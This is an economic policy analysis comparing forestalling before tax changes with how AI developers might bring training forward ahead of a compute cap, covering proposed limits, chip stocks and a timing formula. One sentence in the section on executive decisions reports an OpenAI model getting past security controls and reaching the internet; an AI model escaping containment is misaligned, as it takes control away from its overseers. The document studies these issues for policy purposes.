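| US wind farms, 2012 | Date in law | About a third of cost | 3,100–6,800 MW | 4–13 | 42% of the year's capacity in December | Unclear |
| US electric cars, 2025 | Under 3 months | Up to $7,500 | 100,000–127,000 cars | About 1 | Across the last quarter | 35–70% in nine months |
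| US solar and wind starts, 2026 | 1 year | At least 30% of cost | 134 to over 200 GW | Not known | Over the year | Too early to tell |
| Swiss earnings, 1997–2002 | Up to 6 months | 25–30% more pay kept | Under 1% of pay | 0.2 | Over the holiday | Slight dips, self-employed only |
| Icelandic earnings, 1987 | Under 4 weeks | 20% more pay kept | 1–8% of a year's pay | 0.2–1 | Over the year | None visible |
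| Danish salaries, 2009-10 (delayed) | 10 months | 7 points | A tenth of a month's pay | 0.1 | November to January | All, in January |

The table leaves out the American depreciation allowances of 2002 to 2004 because economists who studied them compared kinds of equipment and did not estimate how much investment moved in total. It also leaves out the income that British people delayed until the 2013 tax cut, because most of the figures are forecasts.

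Of the fourteen cases with a figure in months, four reach four months or more: American asset sales, the special dividends of 2012, British capital gains and wind farms. The other ten are at about two months or less. The size of the saving explains little of this difference. Swiss employees could keep 25 to 30 per cent more of any extra pay, but they earned only about five days' worth of it. American investors realized months' worth of extra gains when the share they could keep was due to fall by 10 per cent, from 80 to 72 cents in the dollar.

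### How the counterfactual changes the figures

Estimates of the excess in realized gains in 1986 usually treat 1985 as a normal year. Gains rose from $170.6 billion in 1985 to $324.4 billion in 1986, an excess of $153.8 billion. That is 10.8 months of gains at the 1985 rate of about $14.2 billion a month. In 1987 gains were $26.4 billion below the 1985 level, which offset 17 per cent of the excess.

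If gains had risen in line with share prices, they would have been about $211 billion in 1986. That lowers the excess to $114 billion, or six and a half months' worth of normal gains. If normal gains were also $211 billion in 1987, the shortfall that year was $67 billion, or nearly 60 per cent of the excess. Lindsey's lower forecast of normal gains puts the excess at thirteen months' worth.

The definition of a gain matters as well. Longton and colleagues give long-term gains before subtracting losses, which were $139.7 billion in 1985, $335.9 billion in 1986 and $167.3 billion in 1987. On these figures, the excess in 1986 was almost seventeen months' worth of gains at the 1985 rate, and there was no shortfall in 1987 because gains were still higher than in 1985. Every version of the figures shows the surge, but it is unclear how much of it was later reversed.

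For the British 50 per cent rate, HMRC's estimate of £16 billion to £18 billion equals 1.8 to 2.0 months of the £107 billion that HMRC expected high earners to receive in 2010-11. The lowest estimate from Browne and Phillips, £10.1 billion, equals 1.1 months.

The upper figure for wind farms has a different weakness. It treats the average of 2012, 2013 and 2014 as normal, so the shortfalls in the last two years must add up to the excess in the first, and the rush appears to reverse completely whatever developers did. If 10,000 MW was normal instead, completions in 2013 fell short by about 8,900 MW, nearly three times the excess of 2012, so early completion could not explain most of the shortfall.

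The size of a response, measured in months of normal activity, also depends on how broadly one defines the activity. Before the American tax rise of 2013, companies announced nearly ten months' worth of extra special dividends. Dividends that qualified for the low tax rate rose by 50.9 per cent in 2012, according to preliminary data in InvestmentNews' *Capital gains surged ahead of U.S. tax increase*, which is about six months' worth if they would otherwise have stayed level. For all the income of the top 1 per cent, the increase was worth 1.3 months. The deadline was the same in each case, but the broader measures include more income that people did not or could not move. Comparing special dividends with all Japanese consumption therefore exaggerates the difference between investors and shoppers.

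### What separates large responses from small ones

Most of the large financial responses drew on a stock that people had built up over years, such as unsold gains or cash inside companies. Such a stock can run low. According to the Congressional Research Service, investors sold so many assets with old gains in 1986 that a tax cut in 1990 would probably not have produced a very large surge of sales. People also don't always use the stock they have. In 2012 many Americans had retirement savings that they could have converted at the lower tax rates, but only a small minority did so. A response doesn't always require a stock of finished assets, either. Wind farm developers in 2012 had no completed farms in reserve, but they could speed up projects already under way.

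Whether people change their timing depends partly on how the cost of doing so compares with the tax saved. A Japanese family that replaced a working refrigerator more than a few months early would have lost more than it saved in tax. Wind developers could afford expensive overtime because the credit was worth about a third of a project's cost. But a low cost doesn't guarantee a response. Danish employees could save 7 per cent of a month's salary by waiting a few weeks to be paid, but fewer than one in twenty of those who stood to gain waited.

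The Danish response was weak partly because employees needed their employers to agree. British owner-managers, who decide their own dividends, took 78 per cent more in 2009-10. But people who can decide alone may still ignore the tax. American donors could have saved more by delaying gifts to charity until 2013, but the top 1 per cent gave more in 2012. Coordination can also succeed. Finishing a wind farm requires a developer, lenders, turbine makers and construction crews to work together, and they managed it in 2012, probably because the credit was large enough for the developer to pay everyone else to hurry.

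A shortage of physical capacity can limit how much people respond to a coming tax change, but spare capacity does not by itself cause a response. American dealers ran short of electric cars in September 2025, which probably held back sales in the last month of the tax credit. Japanese shops had plenty of detergent and noodles in March 1997, yet households bought less than three extra days' worth of these goods.

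A believable date seems to have made a large difference to special dividends. Companies announced at least 39 extra ones in late 2010, when Congress might still extend the low rate, and 473 in late 2012, when a rise was almost certain. But a firm date matters less when acting early costs little. In Britain, many investors sold before the October 2024 Budget even though they had no date or announced rate.

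Besides these five conditions, the response depends on awareness, which limited it in Denmark and probably in Switzerland. People respond more when someone has told them about the opportunity or when they have seen it before.

### How late people act, and whether more notice helps

Where the timing is known, most of the response came in the last weeks before the tax change. Burman and his colleagues found that gains in December 1986 were seven times those of the previous December, though investors had known since the summer that the change was likely. British employers had nearly a year to pay bonuses before the 50 per cent rate took effect, but the OBR's *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts* places the boost to tax on pay at the end of the 2009-10 tax year.

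Waiting makes sense for anyone who can act in a day. An investor who sells in June instead of December loses six months' use of the money she pays in tax, and gains nothing if Congress then changes its mind. For the same reason, an owner-manager may as well wait until March to pay her early dividend.

Slow projects look as late as quick ones because the figures record only the last step. A wind farm that starts up in December counts as a December completion, but its developer ordered the turbines and began building long before. The solar developers of 2026 only had to begin construction by the deadline, and many of the large ones planned well ahead.

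Longer notice could increase the total amount moved, because people who were going to act anyway might move more or because slower activities might become possible. The evidence for the first effect is weak. British high earners had about six times as much notice before the 50 per cent rate as the top 1 per cent of Americans had after the 2012 election. The British moved five or six days' income for each point of the tax rise by HMRC's estimate, and just over three days' by the lowest estimate. The Americans moved about five days' income per point, assuming an average rise of eight points. In New Zealand, shoppers bought early only in the last month before each of three sales-tax rises, although the length of notice varied.

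On this evidence, extra notice does little to increase quick shifts that need only paperwork, but it can determine whether companies build more before the deadline at all. Longer notice may have given owners of property and businesses time to find buyers in 1986. With more warning, companies could have finished more two-year projects before the depreciation allowance ended in 2004.

### Weak and missing results

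The published cases probably overstate the usual response to an announced tax change, because a change with no visible response attracts less interest from economists. They have studied 1986 so closely because realized gains nearly doubled. The four largest responses in the table moved most of a year's activity, but the median across all fourteen is about one month's worth, and even that may be too high for announced changes in general.

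In several cases, people had a reason to act but responded weakly. American executives did not noticeably delay exercising their options before the tax cuts of the 1980s, and Hall and Liebman concluded from this that large timing shifts are not universal. Their data also show no obvious second rush to exercise options before 1994, when the top rate on executives' pay rose by a further 2.9 points because the government removed the ceiling on earnings subject to the Medicare payroll tax. In 1993 chief executives cashed in 17 per cent of the value of their options, a smaller proportion than in any of the three previous years. However, some had already exercised many of their most profitable options in 1992.

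Results can also differ within a single episode. A study of only American share buybacks in 2012, or only Japanese car purchases in 1997, would have found almost no response to the coming tax change.

Some of the weak results are more reliable than others. The Danish records show exactly when pay moved, but the Swiss survey of hours would have missed overtime, and two studies of Iceland's tax holiday give very different estimates of the size of the response.

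### What governments do to prevent early action

The simplest method is to apply a new tax from the day it is announced. The Congressional Research Service sees little reason to expect a large short-run response to a capital-gains tax rise that comes without notice, because owners who were already holding back from selling will continue to do so. Sales could still dip slightly at first as owners adjust to the higher rate. The March 2026 edition of the briefing lowers its upper limit for the permanent elasticity from about 0.5 to between 0.29 and 0.45, which would make the lasting fall in sales smaller too.

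Giving no notice of a tax change cannot stop people from acting on rumours, as British investors did before the October 2024 Budget. Hines and Schaffa (2023), in *Capital Gains Realizations*, argue that a constant tax rate should not make investors hold on to assets for as long as they seem to. They think the large measured effects of capital-gains taxes probably reflect expectations that rates will change. If so, investors are always guessing at future rates, and giving no notice can reduce retiming but not eliminate it.

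Backdating has a similar limit, because people can act before the backdated start. Congress backdated the 1993 tax rise to 1 January, but executives had already exercised their options in late 1992, after the election. To tax those gains at the higher rates, Congress would have had to backdate the rise into 1992, before the new president took office.

Britain used a more specific rule for pensions. In the April 2009 Budget, the government said it would restrict tax relief on pension saving from April 2011 for people with incomes of £150,000 or more. Relief would taper down to the basic rate of 20 per cent for incomes of £180,000 and above, according to the accountancy body ACCA. High earners would otherwise have had almost two years to make large contributions with full relief, so the government imposed a 20 per cent charge from 22 April 2009 on pension saving above a special allowance. The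 allowance was £20,000, or up to £30,000 for people who had saved irregularly, according to the *Finance Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009). Normal regular contributions were exempt.

Suppose someone with an income of £200,000 and no regular pension saving put in £100,000 in 2009-10. At the top tax rate of 40 per cent, the relief was worth £40,000. A charge of £16,000 on the £80,000 above her £20,000 allowance reduced the relief on that part to 20 per cent. She would have received the same rate after April 2011, so she gained nothing by paying in more than £20,000 early.

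The rule compared each person's saving with what she normally did. That required a record of regular behaviour, which a company training its first large AI model would not have. The government also seems to have widened the rule. The original income limit was £150,000, but NHS Pensions' *FACT* (2013), a fact sheet for members of the health service's pension scheme, gives £130,000.

The planned restriction never took effect because the government repealed it before April 2011, as Tax Journal's *Pensions tax relief regulations* reports. The government instead cut the amount people could save with tax relief from £255,000 to £50,000 a year. The temporary charge, which had protected the planned restriction for two years, ended after the 2010-11 tax year under HM Treasury's *The Finance Act 2009, Schedule 35 (Special Annual Allowance Charge)* (2010).

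The charge probably prevented early contributions, since it removed the gain from making them, but the evidence is indirect. Browne and Phillips expect that it raised the taxable incomes of people who would otherwise have made large contributions, but they don't estimate by how much. The same Budget announced the 50 per cent income-tax rate a year ahead without a similar rule for dividends or bonuses, and high earners brought forward between £10 billion and £18 billion of income. This contrast suggests that the pension rule mattered, but income and pension saving are too different for the comparison to show how much.

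Other governments have narrowed what qualifies for a tax break before it ends. Swiss cantons continued to tax unusual one-off payments during their tax holidays, which may be one reason people shifted so little income into them. The US Treasury had less success when it withdrew the 5 per cent spending test for most solar and wind projects, because developers could still qualify by starting physical work.

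Japan took the opposite approach in 2019 and rewarded people who waited. That year's budget included ¥980 billion for shopping vouchers, cashless-payment points, and subsidies for later purchases of cars and homes. This was about a third of the spending that households had moved forward in 2014. Early buying was smaller than in 2014, though these measures were only one of the reasons.

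## Which tax cases resemble a deadline for AI training

By early December 2026, no government had capped the training compute of AI models, so developers had no effective date to act before. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but according to Business Standard, they do not limit how quickly models can improve. Several proposals are under discussion, and they differ in what they would limit and how they would treat existing models.

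### What people have proposed

The nearest thing to a compute cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The limit is low by current standards, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train. People could keep using today's AI, so existing models would in effect be grandfathered. Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach the full agreement in stages, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

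Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different proposal on 22 November 2026. He wants "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'*. Developers would agree not to cross the limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base it partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and hacking below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68.

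*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it might take effect. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) adds that laboratories test their models on different data, so they would first have to agree on how to compare scores.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a longer plan on 30 November. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. He also wants a law to slow the most powerful models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he considered either limiting the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without adequate safety measures.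 He prefers the second option and would have a regulator set the thresholds. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own series of capability limits but did not explain what role governments would play.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has suggested several rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. The rules include a temporary pause, a minimum share of computing power that companies must spend on serving customers, and a ban on using recently trained models for AI research.

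| Proposal | What it would limit | Start | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute of each model, and some research | In stages, once governments agree | People could keep using them |
| Pachocki | Prediction score and other measures | Not given | No stated rule |
| Amodei | Models whose capabilities outrun their safety measures | No stated date | A block on deployment could cover them |
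| AI Futures Project | Share of computing power used to improve AI, or age of models used in AI research | A pause could begin almost at once | Customers could keep using them |

Only the draft treaty would directly limit how much computation goes into each model, so it would give developers a much stronger reason to train early than Amodei's preferred rule would. Under his rule, training a model early might gain a developer little, because the regulator could still block the model's release.

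A waiting period counted from the end of training would give developers a reason to record that end as early as they could, even if no fixed deadline was approaching. Amodei wants developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months, counted from the end of training.

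### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

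According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement is therefore some evidence that a leading developer will give up time when it thinks the reason is good enough.

Anthropic's decision to wait until January is weak evidence of how it would act before a cap. Waiting delayed the training run, but the company could still train the model afterwards. If a cap below the size of the planned run had taken effect on 1 January, the same delay would have prevented the run altogether. An announced deadline could therefore discourage developers from pausing to make a model safer. The tax cases have no real equivalent, because a company can pay a dividend in December instead of January without skipping any safety work.

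### Finishing a model early

A developer with a nearly finished model could stop training before the deadline and declare it complete. This is like an investor selling shares in December 1986, or an executive exercising her stock options in 1992. In each case, most of the work is already done, and a small decision about timing determines which rule applies.

Selling shares before a tax rise is a good comparison for the last days of a training run, but a worse one the more training remains. Stopping training a month early may leave a model less capable than its developer intended, whereas a share is the same whenever it is sold. Developers also have few nearly finished models at any time, while American investors had built up decades of gains on shares they had not yet sold. A rush to declare models complete might therefore involve only one or two models per company.

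Much would depend on how the rule defined completion. Developers usually keep adjusting a model after pre-training, and if the rule ignored that work, they could finish pre-training before the deadline and do the rest afterwards. Inspectors inside the company might notice if it stretched the definition. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept the promise, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

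### Decisions by a few executives

Special dividends are a good guide to how fast a company can act when a few people are in charge. A board could approve a payment within weeks of the 2012 election, and AI companies have changed their training plans about as quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet.

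Dividends are a much weaker guide to how much training a company could bring forward. A company that lacks the cash to pay a dividend can borrow it. An AI company can borrow too, but it cannot turn the loan into a working data centre by the end of the month. Stopping a training run, as OpenAI did, is also easier than starting one.

### Buying chips and storing data

The Japanese family bought a refrigerator before the sales-tax rise to avoid a higher price. A developer that bought chips before a compute cap would also be buying early, but only because it needed them to train before the deadline. The cap would not make chips more expensive, and might make them cheaper if developers needed fewer for training.

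The family also gave up months of use from its old refrigerator by buying early, but a developer that buys chips early can use them to serve customers once the training is over. It loses money only if it paid extra for quick delivery or has more chips than its customers need.

The draft treaty would add another reason to buy early. Anyone holding more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Someone who planned to break the rules would want to buy chips and hide them before monitoring began. Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones, because some owners would refuse to declare theirs.

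Data would be easier to store than chips. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might "frontload data generation" by using their current models to produce training material in advance. This resembles stocking up on detergent, except that data takes up almost no space. A developer would also gain far more than the few yen a bottle that Japanese households saved, so the small amounts those households bought early are a poor guide to how much data a developer would store.

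### Data centres and training runs

The American wind farms are the best match for the physical side of AI training. A large training run needs buildings, electricity, chips and specialist staff at the same time, much as a wind farm needs turbines, cranes and crews. The rush of 2012 was possible only because many wind farms were already under way. An AI developer that learned of a cap a few months ahead would likewise have to rely mainly on data centres it already had or had nearly finished.

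The wind industry also shows how much depends on whether a project must be finished or only begun by the deadline. Suppose a government exempted any training run started before the cap took effect, and counted spending 5 per cent of the cost as a start. A developer could then protect a $1 billion run by spending $50 million. With the money for one complete run, it could start twenty and continue them after the deadline as chips became available. If the rule required runs to be finished, the developer could protect only those its chips could complete in time. The dollar figures are invented, but 5 per cent is the share that wind developers used.

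A model's value is harder to predict than a wind farm's, though. The wind developer knew what its tax credit would pay, but a model loses value when a competitor releases a better one. An AI developer therefore has less reason to pay to rush training before a cap, unless the cap also holds competitors back.

### Research effort

Tax holidays are the nearest match for asking researchers to work harder before a deadline, and they suggest the response would be modest. Swiss employees increased their earnings by less than 1 per cent while their pay was untaxed, and Icelanders increased theirs by at most about 8 per cent.

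The comparison is only moderately good, because those workers each decided how much to work, and many had fixed hours. An AI company can also reassign people. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety work in late 2026 and was moving more than 100 others. Before a cap, a company could instead move staff away from safety work.

AI systems now do part of the research as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. We can't infer from the Swiss and Icelandic results how far a company could expand its AI labour. But AI systems run on chips, so using more of them for research could leave fewer chips for the training run itself.

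### Why developers might respond more strongly than taxpayers

A cap would take away more than a tax rise of a few percentage points, because a developer that missed the deadline could not lawfully train a model above the cap at any price. The developer would not lose the model's whole value, though, because it could still train a smaller one, and the loss might be modest if the smaller model did most of what customers wanted. In the tax cases, the size of the saving explained little of the difference between large and small responses.

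There are also few decision-makers, and the leaders of AI companies already know about the proposals, since some of these leaders wrote them. In Britain in 2016, 100 people received about a seventh of the tax saved by taking dividends early, which shows how much income a few well-informed people can shift when they control their own companies.

But a small group can also agree to wait. Amodei suggested in September 2026 that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he acknowledged that they would need an exemption from American competition law even to discuss this. Without one, companies that wanted to avoid a rush might be unable to coordinate.

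Rivalry between developers is probably the most important difference from taxation. An investor who sells her shares early doesn't make her neighbour worse off. But if one developer trains a large model before the cap and is allowed to keep it, a competitor that waited could be stuck with a weaker model for as long as the cap lasts. A company therefore has a reason to rush if it expects others to, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

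Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The same rivalry also limits how much training companies can bring forward. Companies that fear each other already train new models about as fast as they can afford to, so a deadline can hardly speed them up. An investor in 1985, by contrast, had little reason to sell, so the coming tax rise could change her behaviour a great deal. A deadline would have more effect on a company that was holding back, as Anthropic was in December 2026.

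### Why they might respond less

The most obvious limit on training before a cap is the supply of chips and electricity. If AI developers all wanted extra computing power in the same months, they would face a shortage, as American electric-car dealers did in 2025. They could partly make up for it by training on chips that normally serve customers. A company might accept a few months of lost revenue to gain a model that its competitors could not copy. How much extra training this would allow depends on how developers divide their computing power between uses.

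Models also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model trained with four times the permitted compute would keep its advantage over new models for about 15 months, and one trained with 100 times the limit would keep it for a little over four years. A developer would therefore be willing to pay much more to train the second model before the deadline than to train the first.

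But the draft treaty would also restrict research into better methods. If the restrictions worked, older models would keep their advantage for longer, and training one early would be more valuable. However, governments might later withdraw the exemption. Scher and colleagues want large training runs to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being used. They argue that if a last-minute run produced such a model, governments would have to control its use as well.

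Bad publicity might restrain some companies. Kreiner and colleagues suggest that some Danish employers refused to delay salaries for this reason, and AI developers attract far more attention. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. A company that hurried to finish a huge model just before a safety law took effect would find the timing hard to explain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors therefore did not seem to punish the company for waiting, although his essay contained other news too.

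Public attention has not always stopped companies from going ahead. Rodriguez says OpenAI released a model called Astra in 2026 even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Before a deadline, a company could also argue that it was only doing what the law still allowed, as companies that paid dividends early could.

Finally, developers may doubt that a cap will ever come. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Amodei considered a global agreement to pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Democrats' victory in the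 November 2026 midterms made federal rules more likely, but Trump can still veto them.

American companies in 2010 and British investors in 2024 acted early even though they were unsure that taxes would rise, but acting early cost them little. Training a model early costs more. Suppose, using made-up figures, that bringing a run forward costs a developer an extra $200 million in rented chips and lost customers, and that an exempt model would be worth $1 billion more to it if the cap came. Rushing would then be worthwhile if the developer put the chance of a cap above 20 per cent. The equivalent threshold for a dividend in 2010 was as low as 3 per cent. The threshold would be lower for a developer that wanted the model early anyway, because less of the expense would be due to the deadline. Still, rumours alone would probably bring forward much less training than they did share sales.

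### Chips bought before export controls

AI companies have already faced a restriction that people expected. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded with the A800, a slower model for Chinese customers that complied with the rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared that the United States would tighten the controls. It did so that October, and the new rules covered the A800.

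The newspaper's figures suggest a rush but do not measure its size, because ChatGPT had appeared only nine months earlier and technology companies around the world were ordering chips to compete with it. Orders by similar companies elsewhere might provide a counterfactual, but those companies were competing for the same limited supply.

Supply can limit a rush to beat a deadline. Only about $1 billion of the chips were due for delivery in 2023, and the other $4 billion were due in 2024, after the tighter controls had begun. Ordering early did not avoid the rules, which applied when the chips left for China. American electric-car buyers in 2025, by contrast, needed only a signed contract and a deposit.

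For chip purchases, export controls are a closer match than Japan's consumption tax because they can stop a sale altogether. They are a weaker guide to a training cap, because a Chinese company that received its chips in time could keep training with them for years, while a developer under a cap could use its chips for large runs only until the deadline.

### Models released around August 2025

The European Union set a date that applied directly to AI models. From 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market had to document how they had trained it and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most powerful models had further safety duties. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, so a company with a model almost ready had a reason to release it before 2 August 2025.

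OpenAI launched GPT‑5, its most important model of that year, on 7 August, five days after the deadline (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). It therefore gave up two extra years to comply. It may have needed those days to finish the model, or considered the new duties too light to matter. These were mostly paperwork and safety checks, and did not limit model size.

One launch cannot show whether other companies hurried. The best test would be to count monthly model releases in Europe and compare July and August 2025 with a normal summer. Even a clear result would be better evidence about release dates than about training, since a company can bring a launch forward by a week without training anything sooner.

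## How much AI training could be moved ahead of a cap

Training a model sooner takes chips and time, and developers have a limited supply of both. The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

Suppose a developer trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 200,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The training would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

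A speed of 10^15 FLOP per second is close to the peak of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, but assuming that training runs at 40 per cent of that peak is optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for most training on the H800, a version of the same chip with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, they assume at most 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the same run would reach only about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. They also assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the 90-day run would cost between $650 million and $1.3 billion.

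### How many chips developers have

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives estimates of that power for five large American developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates are in *H100-equivalents*, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. For example, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

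| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

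OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again that year. More recent spending figures are consistent with rapid growth. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. If OpenAI's computing power did quadruple in 2026, it had about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the 200,000-chip run would occupy less than 3 per cent of them.

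### How they divide them

A *final run* trains the version of a model that a company releases. Denain and Wu estimated its cost for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending before listing their shares. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research and training compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model whose training compute is uncertain.

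The next table compares final runs with everything else a developer does, including *serving*, which means running finished models for users.

| Developer and period | Serving | Research and training | Final runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 5% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 34% | At least 66% | 6–15% |

The 2024 row combines Denain and Wu's $5 billion for research and training with Epoch AI's $1.8 billion for serving. The Anthropic figures come from its IPO filing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the research share includes Anthropic's own use of its models. The last-column figures for 2025 and 2026 are calculated by applying Denain and Wu's percentages to research and training as a whole.

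An earlier forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), assumed that 40 per cent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training released models. At that share, developers could raise the compute used for final training runs to only two and a half times its normal level, even if they stopped all other work. Denain and Wu's much lower figures are more convincing because they are based on what companies spent, though they cover only three companies.

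How much training could be moved ahead of a cap depends on what counts as training. Anthropic could increase research and training together by only about half, because they already take two-thirds of its compute. But it could triple its final runs by moving some chips from experiments. Final runs are the better measure because a cap would ban large runs and allow small experiments. The measure is imperfect, since some unreleased models are also large enough for a cap to cover.

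### A formula for early training

Suppose a government announces a cap *T* years before it takes effect, and a developer spends those years devoting *k* times the normal share of its compute to final runs. If its total compute stays the same, it adds (*k* − 1)*T* years' worth of normal final-run training before the cap. For example, tripling the share for six months adds twelve months' worth.

Growth makes the answer smaller, because the training that the developer would have done after the deadline would have used more chips. Let total compute grow *G*-fold each year, and let *s* be the yearly rate of final-run training that would be normal on the day of the deadline. The extra training during the notice period is

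s × (k − 1) × (1 − G^−T) / ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Normal training in the first *x* years after the deadline would be

s × (G^x − 1) / ln G.

Setting these equal gives the length of later training that the developer has already done:

x = ln(1 + (k − 1)(1 − G^−T)) / ln G.

This is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate. The table shows results for a developer that triples its final runs (*k* = 3), and the growth rates are illustrative.

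| Yearly growth in total compute | Training moved with six months' notice | Most that any length of notice allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | No limit |
| Twofold | 8.0 months | 19.0 months |
| Threefold | 6.7 months | 12.0 months |
| Fourfold | 6.0 months | 9.5 months |
| Fivefold | 5.6 months | 8.2 months |

The last column follows from the formula, because G^−T shrinks towards zero as the notice gets longer, and *x* approaches ln *k* / ln *G*. Very long notice adds little because the developer had far fewer chips in the early years. If computing grows fourfold a year, the last year before the deadline provides three-quarters of all the computing the developer has ever had.

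Fourfold growth a year is the best-supported rate for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the base case here is six months of normal training, moved with six months' notice. That figure isn't directly comparable with the tax cases, where the excess is mostly measured against a year before the change. The same extra work equals 8.7 months of training at the rate on the deadline, or 17 months at the much lower rate on the day of the announcement. In a fast-growing industry, a large number of "months" may therefore reflect the choice of normal period as much as the strength of the response.

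### What would lower or raise the amount

The base case assumes that the developer can redirect its chips on the day of the announcement, that every extra run succeeds and that training methods stay the same. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

| Change to the base case | Training moved |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months |
| The developer needs a month to prepare | 5.5 months |
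| Failed runs waste a fifth of the extra compute | 5.1 months |
| The compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year | 4.3 months |
| All three of these | 3.4 months |
| The developer also rents 5 per cent more chips for final runs | 7.5 months |

The last row adds the rented chips to the base case, without the three problems above it.

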